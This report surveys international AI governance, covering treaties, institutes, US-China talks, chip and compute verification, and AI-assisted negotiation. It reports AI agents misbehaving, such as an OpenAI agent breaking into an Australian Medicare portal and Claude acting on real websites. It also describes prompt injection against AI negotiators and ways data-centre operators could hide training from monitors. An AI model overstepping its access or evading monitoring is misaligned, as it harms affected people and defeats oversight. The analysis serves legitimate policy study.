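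### Testing institutes and the United Nations

After Bletchley, several governments founded AI safety institutes, public bodies that test models for dangerous abilities. In November 2024, institutes from nine countries and the EU formed an international network. According to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), the network's members run joint tests of the most advanced models. Shared methods matter because governments that measure a danger differently will struggle to agree on a limit. But the network cannot stop a company from releasing a model, and China is not a member. In 2025, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

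In August 2025, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution creating two bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals and summarise the evidence without recommending policies. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 despite American objections. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings all UN members together once a year, and the resolution scheduled its first meeting for July 2026 in Geneva.

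The Global Dialogue's main advantage is that every country can take part. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the seven members of the G7 group of rich democracies belonged to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while a hundred countries belonged to none. A government that expects to lose from an agreement can prolong a scientific dispute, as happened at the cholera conferences. The panel could make this harder by publishing a joint assessment by scientists from many countries beforehand. Neither the Dialogue nor the panel has any authority over developers.

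### China's organization in Shanghai

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body that will promote cooperation and the "beneficial, safe and fair" development of AI. Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed two weeks later. The United States has not joined, but Yicai (2026) reported that WAICO had 38 founding members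 by November and that China had become the first to ratify the agreement.

WAICO's planned work is mostly practical. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), the RCC, the telecommunications body of several former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. China's foreign ministry says WAICO will concentrate on helping developing countries build their own abilities.

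Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the plans for WAICO with fourteen other institutions and agreements shortly before the signing. They scored how much weight each gives to several principles, then subtracted the total for rights and safety from the total for sovereignty, development and openness. WAICO scored +2, the new UN bodies 0 and the EU's AI Act −2. They conclude that WAICO is the first standing organization designed both to prioritize development and to be open to any state without a test of shared values.

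The index measures the balance between aims rather than the attention given to safety. An institution that gives full weight to all five principles scores +1, the same as one that gives full weight to development and none to the rest. The plans also contained little detail on how WAICO would work. Guey and colleagues gave one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership, and WAICO scored one out of five. The signed agreement has since filled some of these gaps, but the organization was still being set up in November.

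Rival organizations can merge, as the telegraph unions did in 1865. A merger would be harder for AI's two groups because they disagree about the purpose of an international body.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the most complete binding law in Guey and colleagues' comparison. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets strict rules for others, such as software that selects job applicants. Since August 2025 it has also covered general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. If a developer uses more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model, the law presumes the model could cause large-scale harm. The developer must then test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

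A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but those who don't sign must show in some other way that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion. If it could save €1 billion by skipping the tests, the maximum fine would deter it only if it thought the chance of having to pay was at least two-thirds.

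The EU can make rules for American and Chinese companies because they want to sell to its 450 million people. Medieval towns had the same kind of power over foreign merchants who wanted to visit their fairs, but merchants could stay away. Companies can likewise keep a model out of Europe, and the law has much less hold over a model that a developer uses only internally. Binding rules can also change under pressure, as in November 2025, when the Commission itself proposed delaying many of the rules on high-risk uses.

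China also has binding domestic rules. The World Internet Conference lists China's 2023 measures on generative AI and later rules that require labels on AI-generated text and images.

### Standards for systems and agents

Companies have made faster progress on standards that let AI products work together. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, needs to use other programs, such as a calendar or a database. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a free specification for connecting agents to these programs, and OpenAI and Google adopted it within months. In December 2025 Anthropic gave it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, which manages shared software projects. Anthropic stood to gain from wider use of the standard, as Sea-Land did when it released its container patent.

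This was close to a matching problem. Safety standards are harder, because a company that follows them bears costs that a rival can avoid. In December 2023, ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. It requires an organization to identify its risks, assign responsibility for them and review the results, and outside auditors can certify that it does so. The standard doesn't limit a model's capabilities, so a company could have an excellent system for managing risks and still decide to accept a very large one.

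### Talks between the United States and China

In 2024 Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Little more followed until May 2026, when Xi and Donald Trump agreed to start talks between their governments on AI, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Analysts had said beforehand that both leaders were worried about autonomous weapons, cyberattacks and biological weapons designed with AI.

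*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the first dialogue took place by late September, even though Trump was publicly rejecting limits on AI. At a summit in Washington that week, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Beijing did not immediately comment, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the next round would be in November.

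Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence, which usually means AI far more capable than people, but he did not define the term. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

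The incident channel is the more practical step. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and it required neither side to reveal secrets or give up weapons. If an AI agent from one country breaks into a power station in the other, a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. The promise about military decisions is much harder to verify. An outsider could not tell whether "involved" means that an officer approves each strike separately or approves a list of five hundred targets in a minute.

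The United States and China are still competing. Just before the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China.

### Autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. They had discussed the subject for 13 years. Experts have two years to write a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that the United States had proposed five years of work on a non-binding agreement, and that Russia also resisted binding rules.

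While they talked, armies began to use such weapons. Chesterman writes that many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of them because they sympathise with its defence against Russia. Verification will also be difficult. A drone's software determines whether it waits for an operator's approval before attacking, and its owner can change that software after an inspection. Inspectors would have to study the code to be certain what the drone would do, and they would also learn how to defeat it. Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off behind many failed arms talks.

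### Cooperation between companies

AI companies have also coordinated with each other directly. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety research. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models and published the results, which gave outsiders a little evidence beyond each company's claims about its own models.

A harder case arose in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the US government about cryptographic weaknesses they had found. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the National Security Agency then asked them to pause cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. On 5 December the companies replied with *Joint statement from Anthropic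 and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), which announced no pause. They said that they had restricted access to the findings, that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, and that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

These two companies agreed fairly easily, since both rely on secure communications and neither loses much business by keeping the findings private. But outsiders cannot check whether the companies are keeping them private, and other developers have made no such promise. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because discoveries may not stay inside one country or a few companies. If five other developers each had an independent 20% chance of finding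 the same weakness within a year, the chance that at least one would find it would be 67%. Secrecy could then give engineers some time to replace a weak system, but it could not protect the system for long.

Researchers disagree about who governs AI, but Natorski and Chesterman can both be right because they describe different decisions. Natorski finds that states still make the decisive choices in international bodies, even where companies and campaigners take part. Chesterman stresses that a few private companies decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. States also control markets, electricity supplies and chip exports, so they could take over more of the companies' decisions. If AI developers expected regulation anyway, they might come to support international limits, as DuPont did with CFCs.

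### The dispute over historical analogies

People who want new rules for AI often model them on rules for earlier technologies. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. It argues that the best precedent for governing AI depends on what kind of AI people end up building.

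| If AI is… | …the closest model is |
|---|---|
| Very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor | Nuclear technology |
| Very dangerous but widely accessible | Genetic engineering |
| Not very dangerous | The internet |

Vermeer advises caution about using encryption as a model. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, but programmers abroad could write or copy the same software, and the government dropped most of the restrictions in 2000. Genetic engineers had more success restraining their own work. Leading researchers called for a pause in some experiments in 1974 and agreed on safety guidelines the next year. They belonged to a small community, most of them depended on public money, and few had products to sell.

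A single model can move from one row of the table to another. Training it may cost billions and require a huge data centre, but once its developer publishes the weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), anyone with suitable computers can run it. Training also gets cheaper. If a dangerous model costs $10 billion to train today and the cost halves every year, it will cost about $10 million in ten years. A treaty written to monitor a dozen companies would then have to cover thousands.

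The nuclear comparison has attracted the most research. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. They deal with the first years of the atomic age, rivalry between states, international institutions and the safety of power plants. She identifies several features of AI that make it hard to copy nuclear rules:

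- AI is software. If someone steals uranium, the store contains less of it than the records say, whereas a thief who copies a model leaves the original where it was.
- Private companies lead its development. Governments built the first atomic bombs and controlled the technology from the start.
- It changes quickly, so a rule may be out of date before an international body has agreed on it.
- People disagree about the danger. After Hiroshima, nobody doubted that an atomic bomb could destroy a city.

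Chips are the closest AI equivalent to uranium, since advanced ones are physical objects that only a few companies can make. In one study in the review, Mauricio Baker argues that checking compliance with an AI treaty might become no harder than checking compliance with a nuclear one if inspectors focused on chips and developed the necessary methods in time. But hidden chips are harder to detect than hidden uranium because they give off no radiation, and controlling chips does nothing about a finished model that somebody has already copied.

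Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison still gives researchers precise terms for rivalry and deterrence, shows what is unlikely to work, and makes ambitious ideas respectable because serious people once proposed similar ones. Its use in showing what is unlikely to work is the best supported. The Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and a rival would probably see an AI treaty that preserved one country's lead in the same way. The earlier proposals show only that governments may consider an ambitious idea, not that they will accept it. The 43 works are also weak evidence of what researchers in general think of the comparison, because Hatz included only those that drew on nuclear history to make recommendations for AI.

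Disagreement about the risk may be the most serious difference, because it affects all the others. Governments that feared the same disaster could station inspectors in data centres and limit what private companies build. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that in September Xi called for safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs. As with cholera, each government's view of the danger may also depend on how much it stands to lose from the remedy. The United States, whose companies lead, has more to lose from a limit.

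### Does change need a crisis?

Chesterman argues that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis". He notes that the League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations followed the Second, and the IAEA followed the bombing of Hiroshima. If he is right, reformers can do little more than prepare until a crisis occurs.

Many of the institutions in this history do not fit Chesterman's rule. Governments founded the telegraph and postal unions to send messages more cheaply, and the WTO grew out of decades of bargaining. Chesterman himself mentions the Montreal Protocol, which governments signed before the ozone hole had caused a visible disaster. His claim is stronger for institutions that deal with war and peace, but even there a shock has often not been enough. The Baruch Plan failed despite Hiroshima, and the IAEA did not open until 1957.

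Crises are also so common that a researcher could find one before almost any event. If major crises struck at random, once every ten years on average, there would be a 70% chance of at least one in the twelve years before any given date, even if crises had no effect on institutions. To show that crises do have an effect, a researcher would also have to count the ones that led to no institutional change.

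Chatham House, a research institute in London, does look at failures. It compares three crises:

- In the financial crisis of 2008, central banks and finance ministries acted together within weeks. The G20 became the main forum for economic cooperation, and governments created the Financial Stability Board and required banks to hold more capital. Poorer countries had little say in the new rules.
- In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, which locked people's files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but there was hardly any change internationally.
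- Covid-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts and perhaps 19 to 36 million in all. Governments mostly acted alone, and the later Pandemic Agreement left important commitments, such as fair access to vaccines, vague or non-binding.

Chatham House concludes that the 2008 financial crisis produced lasting reform because it hurt all the major economies, experts agreed on the cause, suitable institutions already existed, and a few officials had the power to act quickly. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments argued about the origin of the virus and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization could not make them cooperate. This account is plausible, but three cases cannot show which of the four conditions mattered most, and Chatham House drew the conditions from the same cases they are meant to explain.

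The AI incidents of 2026 met few of them. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). In June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies.

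None of these incidents did great harm, and no international body was responsible for investigating them. The responses were local, much as after WannaCry. Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal tests, and Australia began planning stricter rules. The three-month delay in the Medicare case shows why existing institutions matter, since a government may not learn of an incident in time to respond if nobody is required to report it.

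Small incidents can also become more frequent without producing a crisis. The World Internet Conference cites OECD data in which recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Part of the increase must reflect wider use of AI and more press coverage. Chatham House thinks it takes a rare and highly visible shock to open the way to reform, and people easily get used to a steady rise.

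A warning may have had more effect than any of the accidents. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was very good at hacking. Chesterman sees signs that by the middle of the year concern about cybersecurity was making governments more willing to act. The United States and China agreed to start their dialogue in May. The timing is consistent with the warning having influenced them, but they had other reasons to talk, and their agreements since then have been modest.

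A larger disaster would not necessarily bring the United States and China together. If a Chinese model shut down American hospitals, they might spend months arguing about who was to blame, as they did over covid-19. A failure that froze payments in both countries on the same day would give them a better reason to cooperate, but their officials would need to know already whom to call in the other government.

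## Proposed ways to improve coordination on AI

A government that agreed to limit its most powerful AI systems would have no dependable way to check that its rivals were doing the same, and few ways to pressure a country that refused to join. Governments also disagree about how dangerous the technology is. Most proposals for better coordination address one of these problems, usually by adapting an approach that worked for nuclear weapons, chemicals or trade. Some newer proposals would use AI to help people negotiate and keep agreements.

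### Finding the chips

Most verification plans start with chips, because training a leading model takes thousands of them, and they need large buildings and a great deal of electricity. Aaron Scher and colleagues set out a complete draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button", which would cap chip production, track sales and build limits into the chips themselves. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight such proposals. A full system would work roughly like this:

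1. Countries declare their AI chips and move them into monitored sites.
2. Inspectors follow every new chip from the factory to one of these sites.
3. Inspectors and intelligence agencies search for chips that nobody declared.
4. Inspectors check what the declared chips are doing and switch off any whose use they cannot verify.

The IAEA's nuclear inspections are the usual model. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) reviews the agency's methods one at a time.

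New chips are the easiest to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory those processors need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could monitor these few companies' factories, and governments could close the factories as a last resort.

Existing chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, that 20.2 million advanced AI chips exist and that 15.7 million of them can be traced to the company that owns them. They think further work could reduce the 4.5 million untraced chips to about a million. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covered only 15% of the total.

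The table uses Nvidia's H100 chip as a unit. The last column assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second.

| Chips | Power | What an outsider can see | Time to perform 10²⁵ calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building this size | 1 month |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 10 months |
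| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 years |

In one test with satellite images, a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten also conclude that if a country hid a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, others could not be sure of finding it.

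The difficulty depends on where governments set the limit. Two of the eight proposals would ban training runs above 10²⁷ calculations, which would occupy 100,000 chips for about ten months. The draft treaty's limit is 10²⁴, which 1,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building could reach in a month. Governments will also have to lower any limit as training becomes more efficient.

No method will remove all doubt. War on the Rocks points out that when the superpowers argued over how many test-ban inspections to allow, each side's number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty it would accept, not a figure supplied by seismologists. Governments would have to make a similar judgment about undeclared chips.

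### Watching what the chips do

A company might declare that its chips are answering customers' questions while some of them train a new model. During training, many chips calculate and exchange results in step, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models how an inspector could look for this rhythm at a building's electricity meter. Unlike answering questions, training produces a peak at one frequency, although the electrical equipment can hide a narrow band of frequencies. An operator might also disguise the rhythm with batteries or pointless calculations. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures at the chips' own power supply instead, using recordings in which training is hidden among declared customer work.

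*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every cable into or out of a data centre to compute a short fingerprint of the data that passes. Inspectors would later choose some fingerprints, and the operator would have to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check whether it complies with the rules. If the operator sent false data, it would not match the fingerprints. If 1% of the data came from forbidden work, checking 300 random pieces would have a 95% chance of catching some of it.

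This could ease the trade-off between transparency and security that has caused many arms talks to fail, since inspectors would learn whether the work was permitted without seeing the model. It is still a design, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot system that reruns declared work.

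AI chips could also include hardware that monitors their use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a plan to seal a second processor in with each AI chip to check or restrict how the chip is used. Older chips would keep running for years with few or no such controls. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that methods for cryptographically proving how a developer trained a model still need research.

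Tracking chips reveals much less about research into better AI methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that such research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes because it needs relatively few chips and leaves no other notable physical traces. It suggests protecting whistleblowers and even running sting operations against people willing to join a secret project.

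*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford, concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. That seems reasonable for declared sites, but much less so for hidden ones. Political progress has also been slower than technical progress. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by Chinese and Western researchers, still calls for research on methods that both countries could trust. The American think tank IFP wants the US government and industry to build a fully verifiable data centre, where sceptics could at least try to defeat the verification.

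An AI agreement would also need inspectors. AMC Insights (2026) finds that countries inspect each other directly under 95% of the two-party agreements in its dataset, while 47% of those with more parties use an international body. An agreement between the United States and China could therefore begin with the two countries inspecting each other. But if an agreement had 190 members, direct inspection would involve 17,955 pairs of countries.

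### Chips as a reward for joining

Verification shows who is cheating on an agreement but doesn't give anyone a reason to join it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart discuss shared export controls. Members would keep a common list of countries that could buy AI chips only with a licence from an international authority. A country that joined and admitted inspectors could buy chips freely, and one that left would lose its supply.

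The IAEA already works partly this way. Assadi notes that the agency withholds help with civilian nuclear power from countries it finds breaking the Non-Proliferation Treaty to seek nuclear weapons. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions similarly made it costly for countries not to join.

The comparison is weak on motive, which matters most. Montreal's members wanted outsiders to join, whereas the United States restricts chip sales to China largely to stay ahead of it. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system of AI incident alerts to Chinese officials in September, he kept chip controls out of the offer. Even chips that already had licences were not reaching China that month, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). In November the United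 States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technology and supply chains from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. If controls stay in place whatever China does, they give it no reason to accept limits.

The threat also weakens as countries learn to make their own chips. As an invented example, suppose a country would gain 30 by breaking the agreement, and access to foreign chips is worth 5 a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, permanent access is worth 45 today, so the country stays. If it could replace the foreign chips after five years, it would lose only about 18 and would do better to leave. Scher and Thiergart concede that shared controls would be hard to protect against a country that later decides to break the agreement.

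Some proposals would make chips stop working unless their owners regularly renew a licence. A government that broke an agreement would lose the use of its existing chips as well as access to new ones. But few governments would want their hospitals and armies to depend on a licence that a rival could help withhold.

Deposits might be more acceptable. Assadi describes a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues for members of environmental treaties to pay large sums into escrow, which they would forfeit if they broke the rules. A cartel of railways in the American South used the same device, holding a fifth of its members' revenue. The deposit might have to be enormous for AI. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and a government that expected a comparable gain from advanced AI would forfeit a very large sum to develop it first.

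### Tests that rivals can both believe

Governments could agree more easily if they saw the same evidence of danger. Suppose a new kind of model is dangerous, and each of two countries has an independent 80% chance of discovering this in its own tests. A government that discovers the danger thinks there is an 80% chance that its rival has too. If it will slow down only when it is at least 90% sure that its rival knows, it carries on, even if both countries have found the same problem. A joint test with public results would remove that doubt by making the danger common knowledge.

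A joint test doesn't have to expose either side's secrets. Lawfare describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected a piece of code together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation without revealing the data to each other. Governments could test a model for dangerous abilities in the same way. But Anthropic and the institute had little reason to deceive each other, so the demonstration is better evidence about the software than about how rivals would behave.

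Shared incident records would add evidence from real use. The channel between the United States and China is a small step towards this. The two governments agreed in September to set it up and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). By mid-November they had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Routine reports of minor incidents would build that habit.

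These proposals assume that shared science makes cooperation possible, as better knowledge of cholera eventually did. But unlike cholera, a dangerous AI capability can be useful to governments. A test that shows a model can hack into power stations also shows that it would make a good weapon. Governments may therefore respond to such evidence by speeding up AI development, unless they can agree on limits at the same time.

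### Forethought's designs

Forethought, a research organisation, suggests using AI to make agreement easier. Its series *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) includes tools for coordination, which it explains in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*. Four of these tools are directly relevant to agreements between rivals.

In fast facilitation, an AI system interviews between 3 and 300 people separately, maps where they agree and disagree, and drafts a proposal. People approve it or object, and the system revises it until enough of them can accept it. Standards committees work in a similar way, but one ANSI committee needed four years and eleven drafts. AI could save much of that time, though it could not make AT&T accept a standard that would cost the company money.

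In automated negotiation, each party has an AI delegate that learns what the party wants. The delegates bargain through a neutral mediator, which receives confidential information from each side without sharing it and looks for a deal that suits everyone. This system could consider far more combinations of terms than diplomats can. Twenty issues with two options each allow more than a million combinations.

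Even a perfectly discreet mediator cannot find every good deal, because each side may gain by exaggerating its demands. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a version of this in 1983. In one example, a seller's lowest acceptable price and a buyer's highest are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and each person knows only their own limit. If nobody subsidises the deal and both are free to walk away, the best possible mediator can arrange a sale only when the buyer's limit is at least 25 above the seller's. About 44% of worthwhile deals fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so only about 16% of the possible gain is lost.

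Cheap arbitration would let people send a dispute to an AI judge, which would read the contract, question both sides and explain its decision. It could release money the parties had set aside, and either side could pay for an appeal to a human. Lower costs matter because victims who cannot afford to complain do not deter cheats. In the numerical example of medieval merchants and their judge, a complaint cost 3 and the system barely worked. If it had cost 4, the judge would have had to award at least 4 to make complaining worthwhile. An award that large would have cost the cheat at least 8, more than the 6 his future trade was worth, so he would have refused to pay.

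Confidential monitoring is the design most relevant to AI treaties. Two parties choose an AI auditor and agree on the questions it will answer. The auditor reads one party's records, reports its answers and how good its access was, and then deletes the data. A government could learn whether a rival was keeping a promise without learning how to attack that rival. Forethought lists its designs roughly from most to least achievable, and puts this one last because it would have to be extremely reliable. It adds that nobody can yet provide the security that high-stakes negotiation needs.

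### Experiments with AI mediators and negotiators

Facilitation has the best evidence. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published tests of a system called the Habermas Machine, involving 5,734 people. Members of small groups in Britain wrote their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted several statements for the group, and another model predicted how each member would rank them. The group read the statement with the highest predicted ranking, criticised it and received a new version. Participants preferred the machine's statements to ones written by human mediators 56% of the time. Their views also moved closer together.

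The lead is modest, and the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. The groups did not have to carry out their agreements, so participants had little reason to lie to the machine.

Negotiation gives people such a reason. In 2025 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT reported on a competition in which people from many countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators. The agents then bargained with each other more than 180,000 times. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, while domineering ones were especially good at claiming a large share for themselves. Some competitors used prompt injection, slipping instructions into a message to trick the other side's AI. AI delegates can evidently make deals, but a foreign ministry would have to assume that its opponents would attack its delegate as well as bargain with it.

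### Why information technology did more for commerce than diplomacy

Information technology solved problems that merchants had and diplomats did not, which partly answers Wei Dai's question about commerce and diplomacy. Before online marketplaces, a collector in Leeds could not easily find somebody in Ohio selling the right teapot, or know whether to trust him. The marketplaces made the search almost effortless and gave every seller a public record. They relied on payment companies that could refund buyers and courts that could punish fraud. Diplomats had no such search problem, because fewer than 200 states exist and each already knows how to reach the others.

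States usually fail to agree for other reasons. Assadi, drawing on the political scientist James Fearon, discusses two. Suppose that two countries, A and B, dispute territory worth 100, that each would suffer losses worth 5 in a war, and that A would win 60% of the time. War is then worth 55 to A and 35 to B, so both would prefer any division that gives A between 55 and 65. But if B wrongly believes that it would win 60% of the time, it will also demand at least 55, and no division can satisfy both. A could correct the mistake by showing B's generals its defences, but it will not, because B might then learn how to defeat them.

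The other obstacle is commitment. Even if A and B agree about their chances of winning, the territory A gains may make it stronger and able to demand more, so B may prefer to fight now. Email cannot solve this, because the problem is what A will want next year.

Information technology has helped states most where it let them check each other. Satellites, for example, allowed states to limit missiles in 1972 without inspectors. This suggests that AI tools which only speed up discussion will help companies and local councils more than rival powers. Confidential monitoring would address both of Fearon's obstacles, by letting a state reveal one fact while keeping the rest secret and by exposing a broken promise early. It is the most useful of the proposed tools but also the furthest from being ready. Forethought expects diplomats to adopt these tools more slowly than businesses.

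### Collusion, coups and control of the mediator

People who can coordinate better can also do more harm. The southern railways used the same cartel to change their track gauge and to fix prices. AI delegates that negotiate in secret could help companies fix prices without leaving a record of any meeting.

Coups are a more serious danger. If a plot needs ten officers and each has a 10% chance of reporting it when approached, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. Rulers rely on the fear of being reported to deter plots. A confidential mediator could lower the plotters' risk by collecting conditional promises and revealing them only once enough officers had agreed. It could do the same for citizens who want to protest against a dictator, so the technology is not designed to favour either side.

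Forethought acknowledges these dangers and prefers open forms of facilitation, which are harder to misuse. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* argues that few people have truly malicious aims and that wide access would stop any one group from gaining a dangerous advantage. This is a reasonable answer to unequal bargaining power, but it is less convincing about coups, because they need only a few people and giving everyone the same tool does not protect a government from its own officers.

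Whoever runs an AI mediator also gains power over everyone who relies on it. A small bias, repeated over thousands of negotiations, could move a great deal of money without any single result looking suspicious. A government might refuse a mediator built by a foreign company for this reason alone. If most mediators use the same model, they will also make the same mistakes.

Inspecting the code helps, and according to Lawfare, people can check code much more thoroughly than they can check a human inspector. But a 2015 programming contest shows how experts can overlook deliberate deception in code. Entrants had to write a program that would compare an object with a known nuclear warhead and answer only "yes" or "no". The program had to look legitimate to expert readers while secretly accepting fakes. The winning program altered how much of the data it compared, so an object with very little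 nuclear material could pass. Assadi reports that a stricter programming language might have blocked this trick. Nobody can yet read a large AI model line by line.

### Competition and Assadi's three conditions

Assadi's objection reaches further than any single proposal. He argues that competition could push the world in a direction that almost nobody would choose, as it did when farming displaced hunting and gathering. If countries that hand more decisions to AI grow richer and stronger, cautious countries may have to copy them or lose influence. He sees only three conditions that could prevent such a future:

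- a world government that can ban practices which give a competitive advantage;
- multilateral coordination strong enough to do the same;
- a defensive advantage so large that a community can ignore its competitors and survive.

If competition always wins without a world government, strong coordination or a defensive advantage, the chance that it wins is at least the chance that all three are missing. Suppose there is a 90% chance of having no world government, a 60% chance of then also lacking strong coordination, and a 70% chance of lacking a defensive advantage if both are missing. The chance that all three are missing is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 38%. If better tools cut the 60% to 40%, it falls to about 25%. Assadi doesn't defend any particular numbers, but uses the calculation to show how confident about the future a person must be to dismiss the danger.

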